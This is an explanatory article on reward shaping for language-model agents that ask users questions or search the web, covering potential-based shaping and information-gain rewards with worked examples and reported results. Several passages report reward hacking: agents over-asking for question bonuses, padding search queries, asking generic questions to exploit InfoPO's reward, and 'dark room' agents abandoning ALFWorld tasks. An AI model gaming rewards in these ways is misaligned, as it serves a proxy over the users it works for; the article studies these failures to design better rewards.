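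In that hardest version, the agent's training reward still rose, while the other agents' rewards stayed at zero. The reward included the bonus, which must account for the increase because the agent completed no games. Liu and colleagues suspect that the agent was asking more questions than it needed. A kitchen has many objects to ask about, and they report that in large settings the agents sometimes keep asking different questions to collect the bonus. Rewarding only new and relevant answers had stopped the agent from gaining by repetition, but it could still get more reward by asking about something else than by starting to cook.

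## Which shaping rewards leave the best behaviour unchanged?

Potential-based shaping gives no net reward for going around a loop, such as the bicycle riding in circles. If the designer also handles the end of the task correctly, this shaping provably leaves the best policy unchanged.

### Paying for changes in a potential

The designer first gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is usually higher for states that look closer to success. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the shaping reward

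F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the task's discount factor. In the row of positions that Klassen uses, the potential rises by 3 from one position to the next. A step towards the goal still adds 3, but a step away now subtracts 3.

Ng, Harada and Russell proved that any policy that is optimal with such a reward is also optimal without it, and vice versa. The simplest way to see why is to add up the shaping rewards over a whole rollout, as Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, does. For a rollout through the states s₀, s₁, … s_N, the total is

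[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. The terms for all the other intermediate states cancel in the same way, leaving only the start and end terms. The agent can't affect the start term, Φ(s₀). The end term is zero if the last state has a potential of zero, and in a task that never ends, discounting shrinks it to zero if the potential is bounded. The shaping then adds −Φ(s₀) to the return of every policy, so it can't change their order. Near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal, as Klassen notes, because a policy whose return is 0.01 below the best is still 0.01 below it after shaping.

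Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that any other reward for moving between states can make a worse policy optimal in some tasks. For the user with a regular restaurant, where an answer is worth 0.1, a question bonus of 0.05 changed nothing when the penalty c was 0.2. But if c is 0.12, the same bonus makes the agent over-ask, because the agent then gains by asking whenever the answer is worth more than 0.07. A designer needs to know the penalties and values in the task to choose a safe bonus, but not to choose a safe potential.

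If a language model only scores states and the program adds the change in score as a shaping reward, even bad scores leave the best policy unchanged, as *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out. In Text2Reward and Eureka, the language model writes a general reward function instead, and a bad function can change which policy is best.

### Potentials for beliefs

A question to the user changes what the agent knows, not which tables are free, so a potential that rewards useful questions has to depend on the agent's belief. Eck, Soh and colleagues (2013), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for POMDPs*, extended the method to partially observable problems in this way. Their potential can be an average over the possible states, weighted by the belief, or it can measure how certain the belief is or rank some beliefs above others. The terms cancel as before, with beliefs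 in place of states.

They tested it on RockSample, a standard problem in which an agent on a grid checks rocks of unknown quality. Sampling a good rock earns 10, sampling a bad one loses 10, and leaving the grid earns 10. The agent planned only a few steps ahead, so it tended to take the certain 10 for leaving before it had learned much about the rocks. All three potentials they tried increased the agent's unshaped reward when it planned the fewest steps ahead, and none ever significantly reduced that reward. The most successful potential rewarded the agent for becoming more certain about the rocks before leaving.

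For the Italian request, let Φ be the base-2 logarithm of the probability the agent assigns to the right restaurant. The training program can calculate Φ because it has access to the simulated user's goal, which is hidden from the agent. At even odds, Φ is log₂ 0.5 = −1. When the agent is certain of the right restaurant, Φ is log₂ 1 = 0.

Without discounting, asking the question that identifies the restaurant earns a shaping reward of 0 − (−1) = 1. Asking it again or asking about pasta earns 0 because neither changes the agent's belief. Booking ends the conversation, and the designer sets the potential at the end to 0. An agent that has asked the identifying question is already at 0, so it earns no more shaping reward when it books. An agent that guesses goes from −1 to 0 when it books, so it also earns 1.

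| | Guess | Ask, then book | Ask twice, then book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average outcome reward minus penalties | 0.5 | 1 − c | 1 − 2c |
| Shaping reward for questions | 0 | 1 | 1 + 0 |
| Shaping reward for booking | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1.5 | 2 − c | 2 − 2c |
| Total without the reward for booking | 0.5 | 2 − c | 2 − 2c |

With the full shaping reward, asking beats guessing by 0.5 − c, the same margin as without shaping. Every rollout goes from −1 to 0, and the agent's choices affect only when it collects the shaping reward.

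This holds even when an answer is misleading. Suppose users are right 80% of the time, and the agent takes this into account when it updates its probabilities. If the user gives the wrong name, the agent's probability for the right restaurant falls from 0.5 to 0.2. The shaping reward for the question is then about −1.32, even though the question was sensible. When the agent books, Φ rises from −2.32 to 0, so the total is again 1.

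### The final term

To leave the best behaviour unchanged, the designer has to reward the guesser for booking, even though it finishes without having found out anything. Without that reward, only the agent that asks receives any shaping reward, and asking beats guessing by 1.5 − c instead of 0.5 − c. With c at 0.6, the agent should guess, but it earns 1.4 by asking and 0.5 by guessing. It would keep asking for any c below 1.5, including penalties larger than the value of a correct booking.

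Leaving out the final term changes the goal to "book the right restaurant and be sure about it", but it doesn't reward the agent for repeating questions. It still does less damage than a question bonus can, because the agent can't collect more than 1 however many questions it asks.

Grześ gives a more extreme example, in which an agent chooses between two goals. The first gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000, while the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. From a state with a potential of 0, the agent gets 1,000γ for reaching the first goal and 100 + 10γ for reaching the second. It therefore prefers the first goal whenever γ is above about 0.1.

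Grześ had earlier suggested giving no shaping reward on the last step, but found that this doesn't solve the problem, because the states just before the end can also have unequal potentials. The same happens with the Italian request, where giving no shaping reward for the booking leaves the asker with 1 and the guesser with 0. Setting the potential to 0 wherever a rollout stops does solve the problem. This includes a conversation that reaches its turn limit, even if another rollout continues from the same state.

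Eck and colleagues instead had an agent that looked only a few steps ahead, so they used a non-zero potential at the last of those steps to stand in for the rewards beyond it. Grześ notes that their guarantee therefore holds only as the planning horizon grows towards infinity.

Some recent methods for search agents do not subtract the earlier shaping rewards at the end of the episode. *A²TGPO* (2026) describes IGPO as rewarding every turn except the last by the change in the probability of the correct answer, and giving the last turn the outcome reward.

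### Faster learning, but the same goal

True potential-based shaping can help an agent discover that a question is useful, but it can't make a question worth asking if the task reward doesn't justify it. A designer who wants the agent to take more thorough medical histories than the outcome reward justifies has to change that reward.

Wiewiora showed that, in the simplest case, potential-based shaping has the same effect as changing the learner's initial Q-values. A Q-value is Q-learning's estimate of the return from an action in a given state. Wiewiora compared a learner that receives potential-based rewards with one that doesn't but starts with Φ(s) added to all its Q-values for state s. Given the same experiences, both learners change their estimates by the same amounts. The second learner's estimates stay higher by Φ(s), but this difference is the same for every action in the state, so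 both learners prefer the same actions. The potential is therefore an initial guess about how good each state is, which experience then corrects.

The ideal first guess is the best return the agent can achieve from each state. In the restaurant example with c = 0.1, this is 0.9 before the question and 1 after the answer. Asking then earns −0.1 + 1 − 0.9 = 0 immediately, while guessing earns an average of 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4, so the agent can see that asking is better without waiting for the booking. In practice the designer can only estimate these values, and a poor estimate can slow learning. Wiewiora warns that an agent searching for a goal can take time exponential in the number of states and actions if its starting values are too low.

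Correct potential-based shaping has no effect with basic GRPO, which gives each rollout a single score. Every rollout in a group starts from the same request and hidden goal, so without discounting each one gains the same −Φ(s₀), and subtracting the group average removes it. The four rollouts that earned 0.9, 0.9, 1 and 0 would earn 1.9, 1.9, 2 and 1, which leaves their advantages unchanged, and a group of five failures would still be tied. Shaping can help only if the training method credits individual turns separately. If an undiscounted shaping reward changes the advantages of whole rollouts from the same starting point, it isn't neutral, and the designer should check the final term.

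### Taking back a bonus at the end

Many intrinsic rewards don't come from a potential. For example, an agent might get a reward for visiting unfamiliar states or for observations that a helper model failed to predict. In *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) found a simple way to keep most of these rewards from changing the best behaviour. The agent receives the intrinsic reward until the last step, when the program subtracts the total given so far. Without discounting, an agent that collected nine question bonuses of b loses 9b when it books. With discounting, the amount subtracted for each bonus grows with the delay. If γ is 0.9, the program subtracts about 0.17 for a bonus of 0.1 given five steps earlier.

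The proof assumes that a reward can't depend on actions the agent takes afterwards. Most intrinsic rewards satisfy this assumption, but a reward for asking a question would not if it depended on how the agent later used the answer. A longer paper, *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, 2024), adds a more general conversion method that covers every potential-based shaping reward.

The method later deducts the bonus it gives, so an agent that had learned this would ignore the bonus. Forbes and colleagues argue that the method works because the deduction comes so late. The agent follows the bonus at first. It takes a long time to learn that the bonus adds nothing overall, and it may find the real reward in the meantime.

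However, the agent now receives a large penalty at the last step, so it may learn to avoid the states where tasks tend to end, including the goal. The researchers therefore also tried a normalised version that subtracts the average intrinsic reward from each intrinsic reward, so that the adjusted rewards and the amount subtracted at the last step both average about zero.

They tested both versions in DoorKey, a small grid world where an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The agent earned the intrinsic reward by visiting positions it had seldom visited in that attempt. In the setting where this reward most often changed the best policy, the agent with the normalised version learned the task in 1.26 million steps and then took 51 steps per attempt. With the ordinary intrinsic reward, it needed 6.07 million steps to learn the task and then took 62 per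 attempt. In the mildest setting, the agent learned slightly faster with the ordinary reward, taking 1.46 million steps compared with 1.67 million for the normalised version.

The version without normalisation has the same mathematical guarantee, but the agent never learned the task in the two harder settings. Its attempts there averaged about 635 steps, almost the full limit and no better than with no intrinsic reward. The guarantee concerns which policy is best and doesn't ensure that the agent will find it in the training time available.

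### Rewarding searches that make the answer likelier

*TIPS* (Xie, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) applies potential-based shaping to language models that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The model can search up to four times before it answers, reading three passages each time. After each search, a scorer calculates the probability of an acceptable answer given the transcript so far. The potential is the logarithm of this probability, and the shaping reward for the search is the change in potential multiplied by a constant α. The scorer is a frozen copy of the model, which the training program replaces with a newer copy every 200 updates. The method needs no separate judge, but the designer must have a correct answer for every training question.

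The researchers trained with PPO and tested on seven question-answering benchmarks, measuring exact match, the percentage of answers identical to an accepted one. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 41.71 with TIPS, against 37.28 for PPO with the outcome reward alone and 28.54 for GRPO. The gains were largest on questions that require combining several facts, such as those in MuSiQue, where the score rose from 8.94 to 17.05. On Natural Questions, which consists of ordinary Google queries, it rose only from 41.95 to 43.38. Across five models, TIPS improved on PPO by 7% to 34% in relative terms and added about 12% to the computation.

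A fixed reward for every search that ran without an error did much worse. Under PPO, the 7B model trained with it averaged 29.49, well below its score with no added reward.

Xie and colleagues say that TIPS preserves the optimal policy, but their treatment of the final term doesn't support this. Their proof assumes that the potential is zero at the end, which they say "can always be enforced by subtracting a constant". This works only if every rollout ends with the same potential. In the restaurant example, the guesser ends at −1 and the asker at 0, so no constant makes both zero. The paper's pseudo-code calculates the change for each turn and contains no correction at the end.

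If the actual training program works the same way, TIPS also rewards the model for finishing with evidence that makes the correct answer likely. This reward could be substantial. Xie and colleagues recommend an α that gives the average search a reward of about 0.2 in absolute value, so four helpful searches could add 0.8 to an outcome reward of 1. The extra reward may be harmless on these benchmarks, where thorough searching is usually a good idea and doesn't burden the user. There is also no consistent sign that the models searched or wrote more to collect it. Compared with PPO, average responses were about twice as long for the 7B model but less than half as long for the 3B model. The extra reward would be more of a concern for an assistant that has to weigh each question against the user's patience.

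The missing term also makes it hard to tell why TIPS works. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict the return from each point, and the advantage is the actual return minus that prediction. Xie and colleagues use no discounting and count all later rewards in full, so a correct final term would shift the return from each turn by an amount fixed before the turn began. An accurate critic would learn to predict the same average shift, so the advantages would be the same on average as in plain PPO.

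The improvement must then come from the critic's errors, from reduced noise, or from the extra reward for good evidence. Reduced noise is plausible because the potential uses the correct answer, which the critic never sees. The shaping adds more to the return on hard questions than on easy ones, which may even out differences unrelated to the model's choices. A run with the final potential set to zero would help separate these explanations.

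### How much the choice of potential matters

Changing the scorer or the size of α changes only the potential, which in theory doesn't affect which policy is best. But both choices made a large difference to the results of TIPS.

The 7B model reached 41.7 with a frozen copy of itself as the scorer. It reached only 30.0 with a Qwen3-4B scorer that TIPS had already trained, and 29.0 with Llama-3.1-8B. The last two scores are far below plain PPO's, although the Qwen3-4B scorer was better at the task than the model it was scoring. Xie and colleagues conclude that the scorer has to resemble the model in training, because evidence that makes the answer more likely for one model may not help another. Even a matched scorer makes mistakes. In one failed rollout, it gave a small negative reward to a search that had found the correct answer, *Watchmen*.

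The copy also works better when it is fairly recent. Keeping the same one for all 500 updates gave worse results than replacing it every 200, but still beat PPO. Replacing it changes the potential between batches of rollouts, which the theory allows, although the critic then takes time to adjust to the new returns.

To test the effect of reward size, the researchers adjusted α during training to keep the average reward per search within a chosen band. The table gives the relative change in exact match compared with PPO.

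| Model | 0.001 to 0.05 | 0.05 to 0.3 | 0.3 to 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +1.4% | +7.3% | −3.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% (training crashed) | +11.9% | +3.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0% | +11.4% | 0% |

The middle range of α worked best for all three models. A very small shaping reward made little difference, and a large one could compete with the outcome reward. This is useful guidance for a similar system, but if the final term is missing, a larger α also changes the objective more, so the test doesn't show how large α should be with a correct potential.

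Xie and colleagues also tried giving a shaping reward only when the scorer's confidence reached a new high for that rollout, so that a misleading search was not penalised. This scored 35.20, lower than PPO. They argue that it also preserves the optimal policy, but the total shaping reward depends on the highest confidence the model reaches, which its own searches determine.

### Group normalisation

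Dividing by the group's standard deviation can completely undo a potential's guarantee that the best behaviour stays unchanged. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained agents on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. At each step, the agent predicted what it would observe next, and a rule scored the prediction from 0 to 1. The agent then earned 0.1 times the change in that score, so these rewards could total at most 0.1 per attempt, while completing the task earned 10.

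With GRPO's usual normalisation, agents given the prediction reward stopped doing the tasks. Qwen3-4B succeeded in about 1% of its final tests, compared with 49.5% without the reward. By the end, it predicted every observation correctly but used all 50 steps without completing the task. Models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters ended up the same way. Wang calls this the dark room, after an old puzzle about why a creature that dislikes surprises doesn't sit in a dark room.

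Part of the cause is the arithmetic that made a question bonus of 0.001 as powerful as one of 0.1 when every attempt in a group failed. Successive gains and losses cancel when summed over a whole attempt, but the program compared individual steps and never used that sum, so the cancellation didn't help. Wang tried multipliers of 0.1, 0.03 and 0.01, and the final success rate was 0% or 1% each time.

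Even before normalisation, the theorem didn't strictly apply. It assumes that a situation's potential doesn't depend on the policy, but Wang's potential scored the agent's own predictions. The agent could raise that score by learning to predict better or by staying where nothing happened. TIPS avoids this problem within a rollout because its scorer is frozen, so the model has to find text that changes the scorer's probabilities.

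When Wang subtracted the group average but didn't divide by the standard deviation, success recovered to 51.6%. An agent trained the same way with no prediction reward reached 52.6%, so the shaping no longer did harm but brought no benefit. Fading the reward out slowly didn't prevent the collapse. Fading it out early, while the agent was still improving, did, but that agent succeeded only 40.1% of the time, less often than one that never received the reward.

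## How can the value of an answer be measured?

The value of information is easy to calculate for the Italian request because the example gives every probability, but in a real conversation nobody knows those probabilities. Huang and colleagues estimate the value by simulating conversations with and without the question, which requires generating a lot of extra text.

Information-gain rewards take less compute because they use the probability that a language model already assigns to any piece of text. After a rollout finishes, the training program calculates how much a reply or search result changed such a probability. Some methods track the probability of the task's correct answer, which the designer has to know. Others don't need a correct answer because they track the probability of the action the agent took next.

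### How much likelier the correct answer becomes

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, or IGPO, train agents to answer factual questions by searching the web. At the start of a rollout and again after each search, the training program adds the correct answer to the end of the transcript and calculates how likely the model was to write it. The agent never sees this text. An answer usually has several tokens, a₁ to a_L, so the program averages their log probabilities:

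S_t = (1/L) × Σ over j of log p(a_j | transcript up to turn t, earlier answer tokens)

The reward for turn t is the change in this score, S_t − S_{t−1}. For the question that identifies the Italian restaurant, the reward is 1 bit with base-2 logarithms, or 0.69 nats with natural logarithms.

In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the agent has to find the birthday of the mother of Augusta Marie of Holstein-Gottorp. The first search returned Augusta Marie's own dates and received a reward of −0.39, perhaps because the dates made the agent more likely to answer with her birthday instead of her mother's. The second search found her mother's name (+0.45) and the third found her mother's date of birth (+0.78). A search that looks like a natural first step can therefore get a negative reward. IGPO reduces the effect of such penalties by also crediting each turn with the rewards of all later turns,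 including the outcome reward for the final answer.

IGPO normalises the rewards before adding them up. It subtracts the group's average gain per turn from each gain and divides by the standard deviation, then normalises the outcome rewards separately in the same way. When the average gain is positive, this works like a penalty on searching, since a search that helps less than average lowers the total. Like TIPS, IGPO never subtracts the gains at the end, so the reward can change which policy is best.

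Wang and colleagues tested the agents on seven question-answering benchmarks, using F1 to score word overlap with the correct answer from 0 to 100. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 60.2 with IGPO and 51.9 with GRPO using only the outcome reward. The 3B model gained twice as much, going from 32.3 to 48.9. Wang and colleagues attribute the larger gain to tied groups, which are more common with weaker models.

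Information gain alone scored 53.5 on the 7B model, slightly more than the outcome reward alone. This is less surprising given that the program consults the correct answer at every turn.

That dependence causes problems when a question has more than one good answer. One training question is who wrote *Childhood*, and the dataset's answer is Leo Tolstoy. The agent found a book of that title by Nathalie Sarraute, which was also correct, but received a reward of −0.81. IGPO does worse than GRPO on about 3.6% of the test set, which Wang and colleagues attribute mainly to such questions. The share could be higher for an assistant that talks to users, because it should learn to ask about ambiguous requests. For such an assistant, the designer needs to know what each user meant, which is possible with a simulated user but rarely with a real one.

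### A rerun with smaller gains

In *A²TGPO*, Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026) retrained IGPO as a baseline for their own method and found that IGPO had almost no advantage over GRPO. The table gives exact-match scores. Multi-hop questions require combining several facts.

| Model | Multi-hop, GRPO | Multi-hop, IGPO | Single-hop, GRPO | Single-hop, IGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 46.02 | 44.88 | 54.97 | 55.12 |
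| Qwen3-8B | 46.76 | 47.07 | 55.00 | 55.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.19 | 43.43 | 53.96 | 54.24 |

Chen and colleagues used a stricter score than Wang and colleagues, and a local search engine instead of Google. Chen and colleagues also describe a version of IGPO that uses probabilities instead of their logarithms and normalises the gains and outcome rewards together. Wang and colleagues had tried that version, and it averaged 58.7, so it probably explains little of the difference in results. Chen and colleagues also had less reason to tune IGPO than their own method. Still, a gain of eight points in one setting and almost none in another suggests that the benefit depends heavily on the setup.

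Chen and colleagues blame the normalisation. The first search tends to bring the largest gain because the agent has no evidence yet. When the program compares all turns with one another, first searches get credit for coming first, and useful later searches look poor. Their method compares each search only with searches made at the same turn for the same question. On Qwen3-4B, this change alone raised IGPO's multi-hop score from 44.88 to 46.27, barely above GRPO. Two further changes to how training uses the rewards raised it to 48.06.

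### What to compare a search result with

IGPO compares the probability of the correct answer given the transcript before a turn with its probability given the transcript after it. The turn includes the agent's own reasoning as well as the search result, so if the agent writes down a correct guess and then runs a useless search, the probability still rises.

*IG-Search* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of a search by comparing the real turn with versions in which the returned documents and the agent's summary of them are replaced by those from a different question. The reward is the log probability of the correct answer in the real version minus its average over three substituted versions. The program adds this reward only to the advantage of the words in the search query, since the query determined which documents came back.

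In one group, all five rollouts failed to name the director of the film that won Best Picture for 1994. One rollout searched for "1994 Academy Award Best Picture winner", found a document naming *Forrest Gump* and its director, and earned a reward of 1.58 for the search. Another searched for "best picture movies" and earned 0.08. GRPO would treat the two queries alike, whereas IG-Search reinforces the precise one. At the start of training, all the rollouts failed on about 58% of questions.

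With Qwen2.5-3B, IG-Search gave an exact match on 43.0% of questions, averaged over seven benchmarks, compared with 40.3% without the information-gain reward. When Liang and colleagues made the comparison by removing the documents instead of replacing them, the score fell to 40.3%, so the reward brought no benefit. They argue that removing documents also shortens and rearranges the transcript, and that the model's probabilities respond to these changes as well as to the lost information.

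The raw reward also needed several adjustments. When the program penalised unhelpful searches at full strength, the agent began to avoid searching, and the score dropped to 39.1%. Liang and colleagues therefore apply only a tenth of each penalty. Without a correction for query length, the agent padded its queries because every extra word earned the bonus, and the score was 40.8%.

Good queries can also score below zero if the model already knows the answer. When asked what year the Eiffel Tower was completed, the model gave 1889 an average probability per token of about 84% with irrelevant documents and 66% with relevant ones, which also mentioned 1887. IG-Search ignores any gain or loss smaller than 0.5 nats, which removes cases like this.

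The trained agent averaged 1.3 searches for single-hop questions and 2.4 for multi-hop ones, compared with 2.0 and 2.3 for AutoRefine, the method it builds on. Most of the change was therefore a reduction in unnecessary searches, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to design a similar reward for agents that ask people questions.

### A scorer that doesn't change

In IGPO and IG-Search, the model in training also supplies the probabilities, so the same search can earn a different reward a hundred updates later. CIGPO instead uses a frozen copy of the original model, which keeps the rewards stable and reproducible. GRPO already uses this copy to penalise the model for drifting too far from it. As with TIPS, however, an old copy may no longer resemble the model in training.

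The agent in *CIGPO* chooses which of several supplied documents to read. Its F1 score, on a scale from 0 to 1, reached 0.518, while GRPO peaked at 0.430 before the collapse that left every group tied. The two were level after 50 steps (0.429 and 0.430), so CIGPO's advantage came from continuing to improve after that point. The evidence for the reward itself is weak because it comes from one dataset and one run of each method, and the paper doesn't test whether another varied reward would have prevented the collapse equally well. Each group also had only two rollouts, which makes ties much more likely.

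The rewards tracked success to some extent. Correct rollouts received an average total of 4.06 nats, compared with 2.10 for wrong answers in the required format. But rollouts that broke the format received 2.97, more than the properly formatted wrong answers, because the program rewarded what the agent had read even if its answer was unusable.

### How much a reply changes the next action

Many tasks have no single correct answer that a program could score. For example, there may be several good ways to plan a trip or repair an account. InfoPO, which Kong and colleagues developed for "honorable failures", instead rewards a question if the reply affects what the agent does next.

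Suppose the agent asks which restaurant the user means, the user replies, and the agent books a table. The program takes the exact text of the booking action and calculates its probability given the real conversation. It then replaces the user's reply with the words "No information found." and calculates the probability of the same text again. If y₁ to y_L are the tokens of the action, the reward for the question is

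r = (1/L) × Σ over k of [ log π(y_k | history, reply, earlier tokens) − log π(y_k | history, placeholder, earlier tokens) ]

where π is the model in training. A reply that the agent ignores earns about zero, because the action is equally likely without it. The calculation needs no extra conversations, although it made training take about 1.63 times as long on average.

InfoPO normalises these rewards across all the turns in a group and adds them to the usual GRPO advantage:

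Advantage = outcome advantage + β × g × information advantage

Here β is a fixed weight between 0.1 and 0.5, depending on the benchmark, and g is a gate equal to 1 / (1 + e^(s/T)), where s is the standard deviation of the outcome rewards in the group and T is a constant. When all the outcome rewards in a group are equal, s is 0 and g is at its maximum of 0.5. As the rewards spread out, g falls toward 0.

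How far the gate closes depends on T. Suppose two of five rollouts succeed, with rewards of 0 or 1, so s is about 0.49. At T = 0.5, the value used for UserGym and ColBench, the gate falls only to about 0.27. At T = 0.05, the value used for τ²-Bench, it falls almost to zero.

InfoPO weights the information reward after normalising it, which limits the reward's influence in tied groups. With β at 0.5, a question whose reward is one standard deviation above average gets an advantage of 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.25. By contrast, in the earlier example of five failures, adding a question bonus of any size to the outcome reward gave the two rollouts that asked an advantage of 1.22.

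### What InfoPO achieved

Kong and colleagues averaged the results over 13 measures from the three benchmarks. Some measures are success rates and others are accumulated rewards that can exceed 1, so the averages are useful for comparison but are not percentages.

| Training method | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.267 | 0.326 |
| UserRL | 0.395 | 0.416 |
| RAGEN | 0.410 | 0.407 |
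| InfoPO | 0.455 | 0.481 |
| InfoPO with the gate removed | 0.400 | 0.425 |
| InfoPO with the outcome reward removed | 0.312 | 0.319 |

InfoPO beat UserRL and RAGEN, two earlier methods for training agents over several turns, but on the 7B model nearly all of its lead over RAGEN came from UserGym and ColBench. On τ²-Bench, where ties were most common, InfoPO succeeded in roughly 18% of conversations and RAGEN in 17%. Breaking ties evidently doesn't help much if the model can rarely finish the task.

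Without the outcome reward, InfoPO did little better than no training on one model and slightly worse on the other. IGPO's information gain worked well alone, though on different tasks, probably because its reward uses the correct answer, so pursuing it leads towards success. InfoPO's reward doesn't measure success, so an agent trained on it alone learns to be influenced by replies whether or not they help it succeed.

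With the full method, the number of turns on UserGym and ColBench rose early in training while each message got shorter. On UserGym, the rewards also became concentrated in the first few turns, as the agent learned to clarify before acting. On τ²-Bench, where the untrained model rambled, conversations got shorter from the start.

### Targeted and generic questions

An agent could try to exploit this reward with vague questions such as "Could you tell me more?", since a long reply is likely to change what the agent writes next. To test for this, Kong and colleagues classified the 10% of turns with the highest information reward. They counted a question as targeted if it asked for something on a predefined list of relevant details, such as an order number, and as generic if it was a broad opener that named no missing detail.

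| | InfoPO | Gate removed |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted questions among the highest-scoring turns | 58.8% | 32.3% |
| Generic questions among the highest-scoring turns | 12.4% | 31.2% |
| Average reward, targeted question | 0.359 | 0.241 |
| Average reward, generic question | 0.203 | 0.272 |
| Correlation between response length and reward | 0.157 | 0.352 |
| Average turns per conversation | 10.4 | 13.5 |

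Without the gate, the program calculates the reward for a reply in the same way, but training produces a different agent because the information reward keeps its full weight even when the outcomes show which rollouts worked. That agent talked for longer, and its generic questions earned more reward than its targeted ones. The information reward can therefore be exploited, but in the full method the outcome reward largely prevents this.

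The test doesn't check whether a targeted question was necessary, so the useless question about airlines could still count as targeted. Another of Kong and colleagues' tests has a similar limit. In that test, "good" actions on τ²-Bench earned 0.380 on average and "meaningless" ones 0.017, but an action counted as good if it was valid and not a repetition, whether or not it helped the user.

### Is the reward really mutual information?

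Kong and colleagues prove that the average InfoPO reward equals the mutual information between the user's reply and the agent's next action. Mutual information measures how much one uncertain thing reveals about another. It is zero if the agent would act the same way whatever the reply.

The proof concerns a different reward from the one in the training program. The reward in the proof compares the probability of the action after the user's real reply with its average probability over all the replies the user might have given. The program uses the placeholder instead of calculating that average.

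Mutual information and the placeholder comparison can give very different values. Suppose the user is equally likely to name either of the two Italian restaurants, and the agent always books the one named. Averaged over the possible replies, each booking has probability 0.5, so the mutual information is log (1/0.5) = 0.69 nats. Suppose also that after "No information found." the agent would ask again 90% of the time and book each restaurant 5% of the time. The placeholder comparison for the whole action is then log (1/0.05) = 3.0 nats, more than four times as much.

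In general, the placeholder comparison for a whole action gives the mutual information plus a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the agent's behavior after real replies, taken together, differs from its behavior after the placeholder. This divergence is never negative, so the reward overstates the mutual information on average. Even a question whose answer is known in advance can earn a reward. If every user replies "Either is fine", the reply carries no information, but the question is still rewarded because the agent books after hearing it and would have asked again after the placeholder.

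Averaging over tokens distorts the reward in the other direction. If an agent expresses the same decision in a 30-token command, averaging divides the total by 30, so a reply that changes one word of a long action earns very little.

Kong and colleagues checked whether the wording of the placeholder matters by trying a different phrase, random tokens and a repeated blank token. The average reward stayed between 0.193 and 0.220, which suggests that the wording has little effect. But every version stands for a missing reply, and none approximates the average over possible replies that the proof requires.

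### How much information success requires

A second theorem gives a minimum amount of information for a given success rate. Suppose the user has one of M equally likely goals and the agent must identify it with an error rate of at most δ. According to Kong and colleagues, the information rewards must then add up, on average, to at least

log M − h(δ) − δ log(M − 1)

where h(δ) = −δ log δ − (1 − δ) log(1 − δ) is the uncertainty about whether the agent is right. With four goals and a success rate of 90%, this is 1.386 − 0.325 − 0.110, or about 0.95 nats. Perfect success needs the full 1.386. A success rate of 25% needs nothing, since the agent can achieve it by guessing.

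The formula correctly describes how much the agent's actions must depend on the user's goal, but the InfoPO rewards can add up to less than that, even in the idealised form that the proofs use. Suppose the four goals combine two restaurants with two times, and the agent asks which restaurant, then asks what time, then always books correctly. It asks about the time whatever the first reply was, so that reply doesn't change the next action and earns no reward. The second reply determines which of two times the agent books and earns 0.69 nats. The total is therefore half of the 1.386 nats that the formula gives as the minimum for an agent that always succeeds.

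The proof's error is a step that drops the influence of earlier replies on later actions. The bound holds when that influence is included, but the training program doesn't measure the influence. An agent that collects several details before acting may therefore get little credit for the early ones. In practice, a language model often repeats part of the reply it has just received ("The one on the corner, then. What time?"), which makes its next message depend on that reply. The question then gets some reward, but for the acknowledgement rather than for the booking that the reply makes possible.

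Even a correct bound would show only that success requires information. It would not show that extra information makes success more likely.

### Information and value

Both kinds of reward can be large when the value of information is small. The table compares them for some variations on the restaurant request. In each variation, the agent has accurate beliefs, updates them correctly and makes the best booking after each reply. The last column shows the ideal mutual information, not the placeholder version, and all columns exclude the penalty for asking.

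| Question | Value of information | Average gain for the correct answer (nats) | Information about the next action (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which restaurant? (even odds) | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Which restaurant? (the user picks one of them 90% of the time) | 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| The same, but the user's reply is right only 80% of the time | 0 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Should I use your first name or surname? (even odds) | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
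| Which restaurant? (even odds, but the wrong one is still worth 0.9) | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

In the third row, the agent should book the user's usual restaurant even if the user names the other one, because the usual restaurant's probability only falls from 90% to 69%. The reply doesn't change the booking, yet a reward based on the correct answer still gives credit for it. A reward based on the next action handles this case correctly but fails on the question about names, where the reply changes the agent's next message but not the booking.

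Neither reward depends on how much a mistake matters. In the last row, the user would be nearly as happy with the other restaurant, so with a penalty c of 0.1 the agent should book one without asking. Yet both rewards are the same as in the first row, where a wrong booking is worth nothing. Multiplying the reward by a constant can't fix this, because the constant would have to be ten times smaller in the last row than in the first. Only the outcome reward differs between the two cases, so the agent can learn when to stop asking only if that reward reflects how much a mistake matters and training also subtracts a realistic penalty for each question.

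## What happens when an agent is rewarded for learning about its user?

A designer can also reward an agent for working out what kind of person it is talking to. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried this with a simulated teacher in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*. Their method, CURIO, adds an intrinsic "curiosity reward" to the grade the teacher receives at the end of a lesson. They compared several versions of this reward and found that small differences in the formula made the teacher behave very differently.

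### The teacher and its pupils

Each simulated pupil has a hidden learning style, either hands-on activities or stories, and a good teacher should find out which and teach accordingly. In one illustration, a standard model starts a lesson on the respiratory system with hands-on activities. This delights one pupil, but the other asks to be told what there is to learn. A better teacher begins by asking, "How do you usually prefer to learn?"

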